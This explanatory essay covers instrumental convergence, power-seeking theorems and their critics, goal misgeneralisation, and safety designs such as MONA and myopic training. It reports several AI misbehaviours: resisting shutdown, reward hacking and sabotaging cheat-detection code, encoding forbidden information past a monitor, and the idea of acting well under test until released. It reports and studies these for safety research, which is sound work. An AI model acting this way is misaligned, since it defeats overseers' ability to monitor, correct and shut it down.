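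Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can often do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, which gives it a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. A longer horizon also gives the agent more time to benefit from pursuing other instrumental goals. Suppose a courier robot earns 1 per step but could spend ten steps earning nothing while it fetches faster wheels, then earn 1.2 per step. Over 50 steps, the detour leaves it with 48 instead of 50. Over 1,000 steps, it earns 1,188 instead of 1,000. The detour increases the robot's total reward only if its horizon is longer than 60 steps or, in a task that never ends, increases its discounted reward only if its discount factor is above about 0.982.

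A system also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later. Bostrom considers preserving goals more basic than survival for software, since a program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to last. An agent might still have reason to change its goals, for example by adopting the goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or by dropping part of a goal that probably isn't worth the storage it takes up. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

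### Counting the goals that favour more options

A small example shows why so many goals could favor the same action. The courier robot stands at a junction. On the left is one room, where it would stay for good. On the right is a hallway with three rooms, and it could choose any of them to stay in. Nobody knows what the robot values, so suppose each room's value is drawn independently at random from the same range. Each of the four rooms is then equally likely to be the best, so going right is the better choice three times in four. With 99 rooms on the right, it would be better 99 times in 100.

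This result depends on the robot looking far enough ahead. Suppose every place, including the hallway, pays a random reward between 0 and 1 for each step the robot spends there. A robot that considers only its next step compares the left-hand room with the hallway, so it is equally likely to prefer either. With a discount factor of γ, it compares the left-hand room's reward with

(1 − γ) × hallway + γ × best right-hand room

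The hallway's reward averages 0.5, and the best of three random rewards averages 0.75. Because the left-hand room's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that going right is better is 0.5 + 0.25γ.

| Discount factor | Chance that going right is better |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 75% |

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a more general version that doesn't require choosing a range or a distribution. The proof takes any set of rewards and considers every way of arranging them among the states. If the four rooms are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 arrangements, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them. In the paper, "most" reward functions favour one action over another if, for any starting set of rewards, at least as many arrangements favour the first action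 as favour the second.

They define *power* as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their formula is

power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

where V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the left-hand room has a power of 0.5, because the robot has to take whatever it pays. The hallway has a power of 0.75.

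The result most relevant to safety is about shutdown. Many models of a task treat shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Turner and colleagues proved that for most reward functions, policies that maximise average reward over unlimited time avoid such a state if the environment offers other states where the agent can settle. They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If researchers keep the game's rules but replace its scoring with arbitrary rewards, the best policy usually still avoids the ghosts, because a dead player can reach only the "game over" screen.

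The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees which one it is in, and that it follows the best possible policy, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments. The options must also fork into two sets of final outcomes that the agent can't cross between, and the larger set must contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues proved a related result that holds at every discount factor, but it requires the branches to match more closely, including in when the agent reaches each state. The junction doesn't meet that requirement because the hallway delays the robot by a step.

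The theorem about average reward also covers only where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. It implies that a robot probably won't idle forever on one particular floor tile, but the robot may still cross that tile. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense tend to take it from others.

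### What the random draw assumes

The junction result relies on treating the rooms as separate outcomes that a goal could rank in any order. Suppose the left-hand room contains ten desks and somebody lists each desk as an end state. The left now has ten end states and the right still has three, so this change in description alone lowers the chance that going right is better from 75 per cent to about 23 per cent (3 in 13).

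Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses a similar example against Turner and colleagues. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, which would make it easy to build harmless agents. Someone could reply that the agent would value all the sheep-counting states about equally. But they would then be giving up the assumption that made shutdown look unattractive, because a given number of states would no longer always carry the same weight.

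Thorstad also objects that an agent maximises its own values, regardless of what most rearrangements of those values would favour. The theorem could still matter if small differences in training might easily have produced one of the other arrangements, but someone would have to show that. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so the arrangements should not all be treated as equally likely. They added that specifying a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking may still be hard.

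In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument, though he doubts that it is realistic, since training a system for a particular task probably makes a desire to do that task more likely than the countless alternatives. He assumes that an agent's desires are no more likely to favour one possible world than another, that they are as likely to fall a given amount above the average as below it, and that how much the agent values one world is independent of how much it values any other. A "world" here includes what the agent does along the way, so an agent calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to stop to seize more computers, even if they would help.

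Under these assumptions, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either action in a one-off choice between two. This gives no general reason to expect an agent to prefer acquiring resources, improving its own abilities or protecting itself. For example, a robot whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by doing any of these things.

Gallow does find weaker tendencies. An agent with random desires is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, and it is often more likely than not to keep its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them and be certain of getting the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if the values of the outcomes are random and independent, keeping them is better two times in three.

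It also tends to prefer actions that lead to more choices later, as in the junction example. But preferring more choices isn't the same as tending to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. With up to ten rounds, there are 11 possible plans, and ten of them begin by pulling the trigger. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably risk its life at once. Gallow adds that futures without humans might offer an agent fewer choices, because people's actions keep creating new decisions.

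### Replies and a stronger sense of power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the convergence argument using weaker assumptions about how goals are drawn. He assumes that all outcomes are interchangeable, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, but not that the values of different outcomes are independent. He measures an agent's power by the range of *lotteries* over final outcomes it can bring about, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each.

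If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with the larger set. The problem with the desks doesn't affect this conclusion, because describing the rooms in more detail doesn't remove any of the extra lotteries. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose the position that offers it. Suppose more money would raise a courier's chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, whatever its goal. Any courier with a preference would take the money, and would accept up to a one-in-seven risk of total failure to get it, since 6/7 of 70 per cent is 60 per cent.

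Tarsney proves a weaker result when one position merely offers more options of the same kind, as at the junction. The agent is then at least as likely to choose that position, but not always more likely.

Survival fits the first pattern under some simplifying assumptions. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, and a surviving agent could get the same result by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because the agent can always ignore it.

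Tarsney and Gallow seem to conflict largely because they define outcomes differently. In Tarsney's model, an agent cares only about how things end, so extra options can't make it worse off. In Gallow's, it can also care about how it got there, so an agent that survives by doing nothing isn't in quite the same world as one that was destroyed. Which model is more accurate depends on what training makes a system care about, and that can't be determined from either proof. Tarsney also accepts that real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, in which case neither option may count as giving the agent more power. He thinks convergence would predict behaviour better if an agent had a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, because such power would leave few goals out of its reach.

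Even then, the argument for catastrophe needs more steps. An agent has to pursue power rather than merely be able to use it, and pursue enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Tarsney adds that the argument also requires it to be hard for developers to be confident, before they release a system, that they have trained out its tendency to pursue power. He regards whether this would be hard as an open question.

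In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that arguments like Bostrom's also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, such as raising the probability of achieving it. The paper examines whether existing accounts can support those arguments.

Another version of the argument draws plans at random instead of goals. *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* quotes Rob Bensinger's claim that the danger lies in plans. Bensinger argues that if someone picked a random plan from all those that would achieve a hugely ambitious technological goal, carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, whatever produced the plan. This avoids Gallow's questions about desires but raises a similar one, since no AI system picks its plans at random. A model trained on human writing and human feedback will tend to propose plans like those people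 make. It is uncertain how much that would protect anyone if the task were well beyond what people have done.

### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

These arguments concern what else a system would pursue once it has some goal. A more immediate concern is that training may produce a different goal from the one developers intended. In *reward misspecification*, the reward itself is wrong. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for minimising the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the reward is right in every training situation, but the system learns something else that happened to earn the same reward. For example, the robot in the first section learned to head for lifts because the parcels were always beside them.

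The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin was somewhere else. The agent still avoided the monsters and cleared the obstacles, but it often used these skills to reach the end of the level, running straight past the coin.

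That combination makes goal misgeneralisation different from an ordinary failure in an unfamiliar situation. An agent that forgot how to jump would fall into the first pit and stop, but one that jumps well towards the wrong target can keep going, and the further it can go, the more it can do before anyone notices. Developers can't detect the problem from the training results, because "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same score on every training level. Langosco and colleagues found that the failure became much less common when they moved the coin in even a small share of the training levels, but this helps only if developers have thought of the difference between the two goals.

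Other agents have shown the same pattern. One learned to open chests with keys, but in levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and neglected the chests. Another learned to chop down trees as fast as possible where trees were plentiful, then did the same elsewhere and caused deforestation.

Thorstad argues that language models are much less prone to this, because they have learned from text covering most of human knowledge. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would collect keys and ignore chests, it replied that this would defeat the purpose of the game. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had imagined a badly instructed system giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and GPT-4o refused to consider that strategy too.

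These answers show that the model understands the mistake, but they are weak evidence that a model wouldn't make it while acting. In the tests described earlier, the model that Arghal and colleagues studied sometimes fetched a key it didn't need, and one of the models that Everitt and colleagues tested skipped measurements right after writing that it should take them. Still, Thorstad is right that the clearest cases of goal misgeneralisation come from very simple agents, and that none comes close to the scale of failure the catastrophe argument requires.

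A more worrying result came in late 2025, when researchers at Anthropic reported on a language model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, for example by making tests appear to pass. The model then misbehaved in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though it still cheated. The model apparently learned from what the cheating meant in context as well as from which actions earned the reward. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so the experiment shows that this misbehaviour can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

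Language models have also resisted being switched off, as the convergence argument predicts. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a list of mathematics problems. Researchers at Google DeepMind then studied a similar case with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that the resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems. The model seems to have been trying to complete its task under unclear instructions. That explanation is milder than a general desire to survive, but it still fits Bostrom's argument, in which a system may avoid shutdown in order to complete its task.

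### Whether capable systems have to pursue goals

Some writers have argued that any sufficiently capable system will end up pursuing a goal, because a system without consistent preferences can be exploited. Suppose a system prefers job A to job B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap a job for one it prefers. After three swaps, it will have paid 3 and be back with the job it started with. *Coherence theorems* show that, under certain conditions, an agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. These writers argue that training should remove wasteful behaviour and therefore produce an agent of this kind.

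Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the theorem on power-seeking, argued in 2018 that this doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. If a utility function can rank entire histories of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches is optimal for a function that gives 1 to the history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other. For the same reason, any policy without randomness gets the maximum score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure if its own actions count as the outcome. To predict that a system will gather resources or resist shutdown, one also has to assume that its utility function is fairly simple and about something in the outside world, which the theorems don't establish. Tarsney is also sceptical of the argument from sure losses, although he uses expected-utility maximisation as a working assumption.

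Shah's argument shows that goal-directed AI isn't inevitable, but developers may build it anyway. Tarsney notes that a system that can carry out complex plans on its own could be very valuable, because it can take over work that people now do. Developers already put language models in harnesses that give them a goal and let them act on the results. They also train the models on whether whole tasks succeed, so a model that looks for a way around an obstacle earns more reward than one that stops there.

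Training a system to produce useful results doesn't necessarily give it a single goal that governs everything it does. An agent can pursue a task persistently without having any aims beyond it, or it can have many competing aims, as Thorstad thinks people do. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* argues that the risk depends on whether a system stores a preferred outcome and pursues it across contexts, which would make the system harder to predict and stop.

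### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

If capable systems do fail on long tasks, they could fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting inconsistently. Hägele and colleagues, in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), tried to measure which is more common. They gave models the same task many times and split their errors into *bias*, the part that stays the same from run to run, and *variance*, the part that changes. In its simplest form, their measure is

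incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a courier should stop at door 10. If it always stops at door 14, its squared bias is 16, its variance is 0, and its incoherence is 0. If it stops at door 6 half the time and door 14 the other half, it is right on average, but its variance is 16 and its incoherence is 1. If it alternates between doors 12 and 16, its average is 14, its squared bias is 16, its variance is 4, and its incoherence is 0.2.

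The tests included science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model spent reasoning and acting, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger models were more consistent on easy tasks but more incoherent than smaller ones in several settings. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimises a simple function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right goal before they learned to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

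Incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system improves. If a courier's squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 1, its incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.5, although its total error falls from 20 to 2. The remaining errors may also be the more dangerous ones if they are rare but deliberate. Most of the tasks have a right answer that the model is trying to give, so the errors are mainly mistakes, and measuring them reveals little about what a system would do if it had a different aim.

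A system with a steady goal could still fail in varied ways. A courier determined to avoid being switched off might hide in one room today and another tomorrow, or behave perfectly when it saw no opportunity. To detect such a goal, researchers would have to change the circumstances and check whether the behaviour still served the same end, as Kenton and colleagues proposed. The study is weaker evidence that long tasks make a wrong goal unlikely than that they make models less reliable, which fits the earlier findings on self-conditioning.

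## Designs that limit how far ahead a system optimises

The courier robot's detour to fetch faster wheels was worthwhile only if its horizon was longer than 60 steps. If its training had credited each step only with results from the next ten steps, the robot would have gained nothing by learning the detour. Developers apply this idea in *myopic systems*, which they train or build to consider only near-term results. Instrumental goals such as gaining resources tend to bring benefits late, so a system with a short horizon is less likely to learn to pursue them. Developers also don't have to work out first which long-term goals would be safe.

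Myopic training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, though, because it removes only one source of far-sighted behaviour. Language models start by learning to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained scores one move at a time, but it learned to do this from the scores of Stockfish, which searches many moves ahead.

### Four limits that people confuse

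A *low discount factor* reduces the weight of distant rewards but never to zero, so a large enough reward can still determine what the system does. With a factor of 0.5, the courier robot ignores the job worth 10, but it would still pass up the job worth 2 next door for one worth 1,000 that was nine steps away, since 1,000 × 0.5⁸ is about 3.9.

With *short training episodes*, the agent's score adds up the rewards within one episode and excludes any that come later, but the agent can plan as far ahead as the episode's end. Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described one such design on the Center for AI Policy Podcast in 2024. The agent talks to a person in a sealed room. To leave, the person presses a button that ends the episode before the door opens. The agent may understand how its words will affect the world outside, but those effects can't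 change its reward. Cohen thinks developers could build this, although an agent shut in a room would be inconvenient for many commercial uses. The design controls only the agent's reward, and the agent may learn a different goal, as the one in CoinRun did.

A *time-limited task* is an instruction with a deadline, such as "deliver this parcel by noon". The deadline doesn't determine how developers trained the system or how long the effects of its actions last. For example, a robot trying to meet the noon deadline could take another robot's battery and disrupt deliveries that afternoon.

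Finally, a system may have *no goal of its own*. A climate model predicts conditions decades ahead, but nothing in it selects forecasts for their effects. Such a system can predict much further ahead than a myopic agent, which pursues a short-term goal.

### How MONA works

*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, or MONA, is a method for training an agent on one step at a time without making it useless at long tasks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed it to counter *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want if they understood it. They focused mainly on *multi-step* hacks, which require at least two steps.

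Ordinary reinforcement learning scores an action by its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, r + γV(s′). MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's approval:

score = r + A(s, a)

Here A(s, a) is the overseer's estimate of how much action a, taken in state s, will help with the rest of the task. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later, without seeing what actually follows.
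3. Training adds this approval to the immediate reward.
4. Training adjusts the agent's choice of that action using this sum alone, whatever happens on later steps.

Suppose the courier's overseer knows the corridor and gives the first step right an approval of 7.29. That beats the 2 available to the left, so the robot goes right without learning anything from the distant reward. Now suppose the robot could put a box over the sensor that counts deliveries, which would make one delivery count twice. Ordinary reinforcement learning would pass the doubled reward back to the step that covered the sensor, so the robot would learn to cover it. Under MONA, the reward for that step depends only on how much the overseer approves of it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the trick to avoid rewarding it, as long as covering the sensor doesn't look like progress.

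Farquhar and colleagues proved that if the approval equals the correct value function, MONA finds the best possible policy. It does so for the same reason that an ideal potential lets a robot act correctly by looking only at its next reward. If the approval instead reflects how well a human expert would do from each state, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on imitation. But the agent still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current action, for example by persuading a human that a bad step is good.

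### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

In the first test environment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader rewarded test cases for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple test cases that its code could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward and wrote better code. Both methods used the same rewards, and the pattern held across ten training runs of each. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer to leave training something to improve.

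The loan environment tested whether an agent would hide its reasoning. The same model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time.

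With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, this model's accuracy fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

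In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's signal, so it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began. If so, the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce hidden reasoning, but not that the penalty caused it.

Camera Dropbox, a small grid with two boxes and a hole, was used to test longer sequences of actions. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect the agent to deliver only one. An agent with a long enough horizon learns to block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. An agent trained with MONA, which has a horizon of one step, didn't learn this. Training with MONA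 also removed the behaviour from an agent that had already learned it.

Farquhar and colleagues also tried horizons between these extremes and found that longer horizons made camera-blocking more likely. When they added errors to the overseer's approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, they found a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

### What MONA costs

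An agent trained this way learns only strategies that make sense to its overseer, so it misses good ones that nobody understands. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move turned out to be brilliant, but an overseer wouldn't have approved it in advance because it looked like a blunder to experts.

The three environments provide little evidence of how large this loss is, because in each of them the strategy that MONA missed was a form of cheating. A fair estimate would need tasks where surprising strategies are sometimes good. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time. They recommended better monitoring instead, and expected MONA to matter once overseers could no longer detect or fix the worst reward hacks.

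MONA also can't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognised each test case and printed the expected answer. Designers therefore have to keep steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and nobody knows how small that is for a very capable system. A longer horizon also doesn't always produce a better result. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the action that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss on the third.

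Deciding where the approval comes from is also difficult, because basing it on what actually happens after each action can make it more accurate but brings the original problem back. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the final decision, and the approval depended on how good that decision was. The agent again learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen copy responded to it. An overseer who relied on a prediction market could have a similar problem, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, which would lead the overseer to approve it.

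Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the exact approval with approval from simple models trained on examples. For comparison, he used data that the original researchers had released from agents with small neural networks:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
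| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent didn't cheat, but it did very little useful work. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to cheat, so the zero in the last row isn't good evidence of safety. Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most used a single random seed. With longer training, the agent might have learned the task, or it might have started blocking the camera. These results don't show whether MONA works with the imperfect overseers that real projects would have.

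### Services and scientists

Other researchers would avoid building a general agent at all. In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed treating advanced AI as a collection of *services*, each of which does a bounded task with limited time and resources, delivers its result and stops. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and another improve the software of the rest. Together they could do everything a superhuman agent could, but none would need a goal beyond its current task. Drexler did not claim that this would make agents harmless or prevent anyone from building them. The proposal assumes that agents are a concern, as a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* makes clear.

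*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further by proposing a *Scientist AI* that explains the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty as probabilities. The system's intended uses are speeding up scientific research, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping people build more powerful systems safely. For instance, a Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the courier robot's planned route would injure someone, and the robot's software could block the route if that chance exceeded a set limit.

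Even a system that only answers questions might affect the world through its answers. If people trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to make forecasts that cause what they predict. Bengio and colleagues suggest fixing the training objective so that it doesn't depend on interactions with the real world. They also suggest asking counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody saw the forecast.

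The 2025 paper sets out a research plan and does not test a working system. Later that year, Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea. Critics have welcomed the direction but questioned whether the line between agents and non-agents is as sharp as the plan requires. If a system can reliably answer "which step would get the parcel delivered?", a short program can repeatedly send it that question and carry out each answer. Together, the program and the system form an agent, even though the system itself has not changed.

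### Whether tools remain tools

Supporters of these proposals usually contrast agents with *tool AIs*, which provide information while humans approve and carry out every action. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agents will outcompete tools. Agents will be more economically valuable because they don't have to wait for a human, and more intelligent because learning and thinking involve actions, such as choosing which data to look at or which calculation to do next, and reinforcement learning can improve those choices.

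The economic part of this argument has held up well, because developers quickly put language models into harnesses that let them run commands for hours. The claim about intelligence is harder to judge. Much of a modern model's ability comes from training to predict a fixed collection of text, and some researchers expect large predictive models to keep providing most of agents' intelligence. But training with rewards has also made models better at long calculations and plans, as Gwern would expect.

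*Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason why the boundary might not hold. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to deliver a building's parcels, using whatever resources the owner has. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be better at directing robots than any human, so the best plan may be to put the tool in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting power, and the owner might well agree.

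How a tool scores its plans also affects whether it tries to persuade people to follow them. Arbital's *Advanced nonagent* describes an *oracle*, which writes plans for humans to carry out. If the oracle scores a plan by the expected result of showing it to people, persuasiveness can raise the score, because a plan that nobody follows achieves nothing. If it scores each plan on the assumption that people will follow it, persuasiveness makes no difference to the score. The two oracles would look much the same from outside.

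Limiting each part of a system may also fail to limit the whole. Suppose four robots stand along a corridor, and each earns a reward of 1 for passing a parcel to the neighbour on its right. None considers more than one step, but together they carry the parcel to the far end. Temporal-difference learning similarly passes a distant reward back to the start one step at a time. Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator resemble Drexler's services, and together they can work on one goal for hours.

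The robots' long-range goal is in the handover rule, where an engineer can read and change it. A goal that emerges from training is harder to find. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when MONA's horizon is longer than one step, the agent's current choice depends partly on its next choice, which depends partly on a slightly later reward. They couldn't predict the effect of this chain, though they thought it was probably less dangerous than optimising directly for the distant future.

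Cohen told Kraus that the danger of chaining systems together depends on how they learned. A hierarchy of systems that imitate humans should behave roughly like an organisation of humans, however capable the imitators become. In a hierarchy of reinforcement learners, one capable agent could seize control of the rewards and offer the others the maximum reward, so the agents meant to supervise it would have no incentive to object.

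### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments forbid the development of *long-term planning agents* capable enough to escape human control, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period. Reinforcement learners with long horizons are the main example. Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people.

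The case for the ban starts from the claim that an agent that maximises reward would, if it could, take control of whatever supplies its reward. It would then remove anything that might interfere, including people who could switch it off. Cohen lists several conditions for this conclusion. The agent must be at least as good as humans at forming hypotheses about the world, and it must seek information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It must be unable to rule out in advance that tampering with its reward would benefit it, and it must be able to test this without giving up much. Taking control must also be possible.

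These conditions are open to doubt, because an agent trained with rewards may end up pursuing something other than reward. The disagreements between Gallow, Tarsney and Thorstad show how much depends on which goals training produces. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be harmless or even "magnificent". He supports a ban because, he argues, nobody yet knows how to build a highly capable one that would turn down a chance to escape control, or how to check that it would.

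Cohen and colleagues argue that ordinary safety testing wouldn't settle the matter. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape, it may succeed. If they give it a fake one, such as a simulated network, a capable agent may realise that it is being tested and behave well until people release it. Years of successful tests on agents that couldn't recognise a test would then be no guide to agents that can. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, stresses the same dilemma. Probing a system's internal activations might help because it doesn't rely on fooling the system, but the clearest successes so far involve small networks that play games.

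The most practical objection is that the ban would cover useful systems. Cohen agrees that it would, and says better research could reduce the number but that governments can't safely wait for it. In 2024, he called language models a hybrid of imitation and reinforcement learning that owed its strength mainly to imitation. Since then, developers have relied much more on rewards for completing whole tasks, which moves their main products closer to the systems he wants to ban and makes the problem harder.

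The definition also depends on what an algorithm was designed to do, so it might miss a network that learned to plan without anyone intending it, as the Sokoban network did. Someone would also have to decide what counts as "long" and "sufficiently capable". Cohen suggested listing dangerous abilities and estimating the computation needed to produce them, but admitted that this was crude. His rough guesses at a safe threshold ranged from 10 to the power of twenty-something operations to 10 to the power of thirty-something. A national ban would also need treaties or export controls to have much effect abroad.

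### What laws and companies measure instead

The main AI laws do not appear to use planning horizon as a criterion. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10²⁶. *Position* (2025), a paper on regulating AI agents, argues that training computation does not account for the planning a system does when people use it. It proposes regulating agents based on the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously.

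Some company policies have come closer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed "long-range autonomy" as an area for research but set no threshold for it that would trigger safeguards. Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours was a signal for further evaluation. Like METR's time horizon, this signal measures task length rather than planning.

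A legal limit on planning horizons would be hard to enforce. An inspector could read the discount factor or episode length in a developer's training code, but neither number limits how far ahead the finished model can plan once a harness gives it a plan file and calls it a thousand times.
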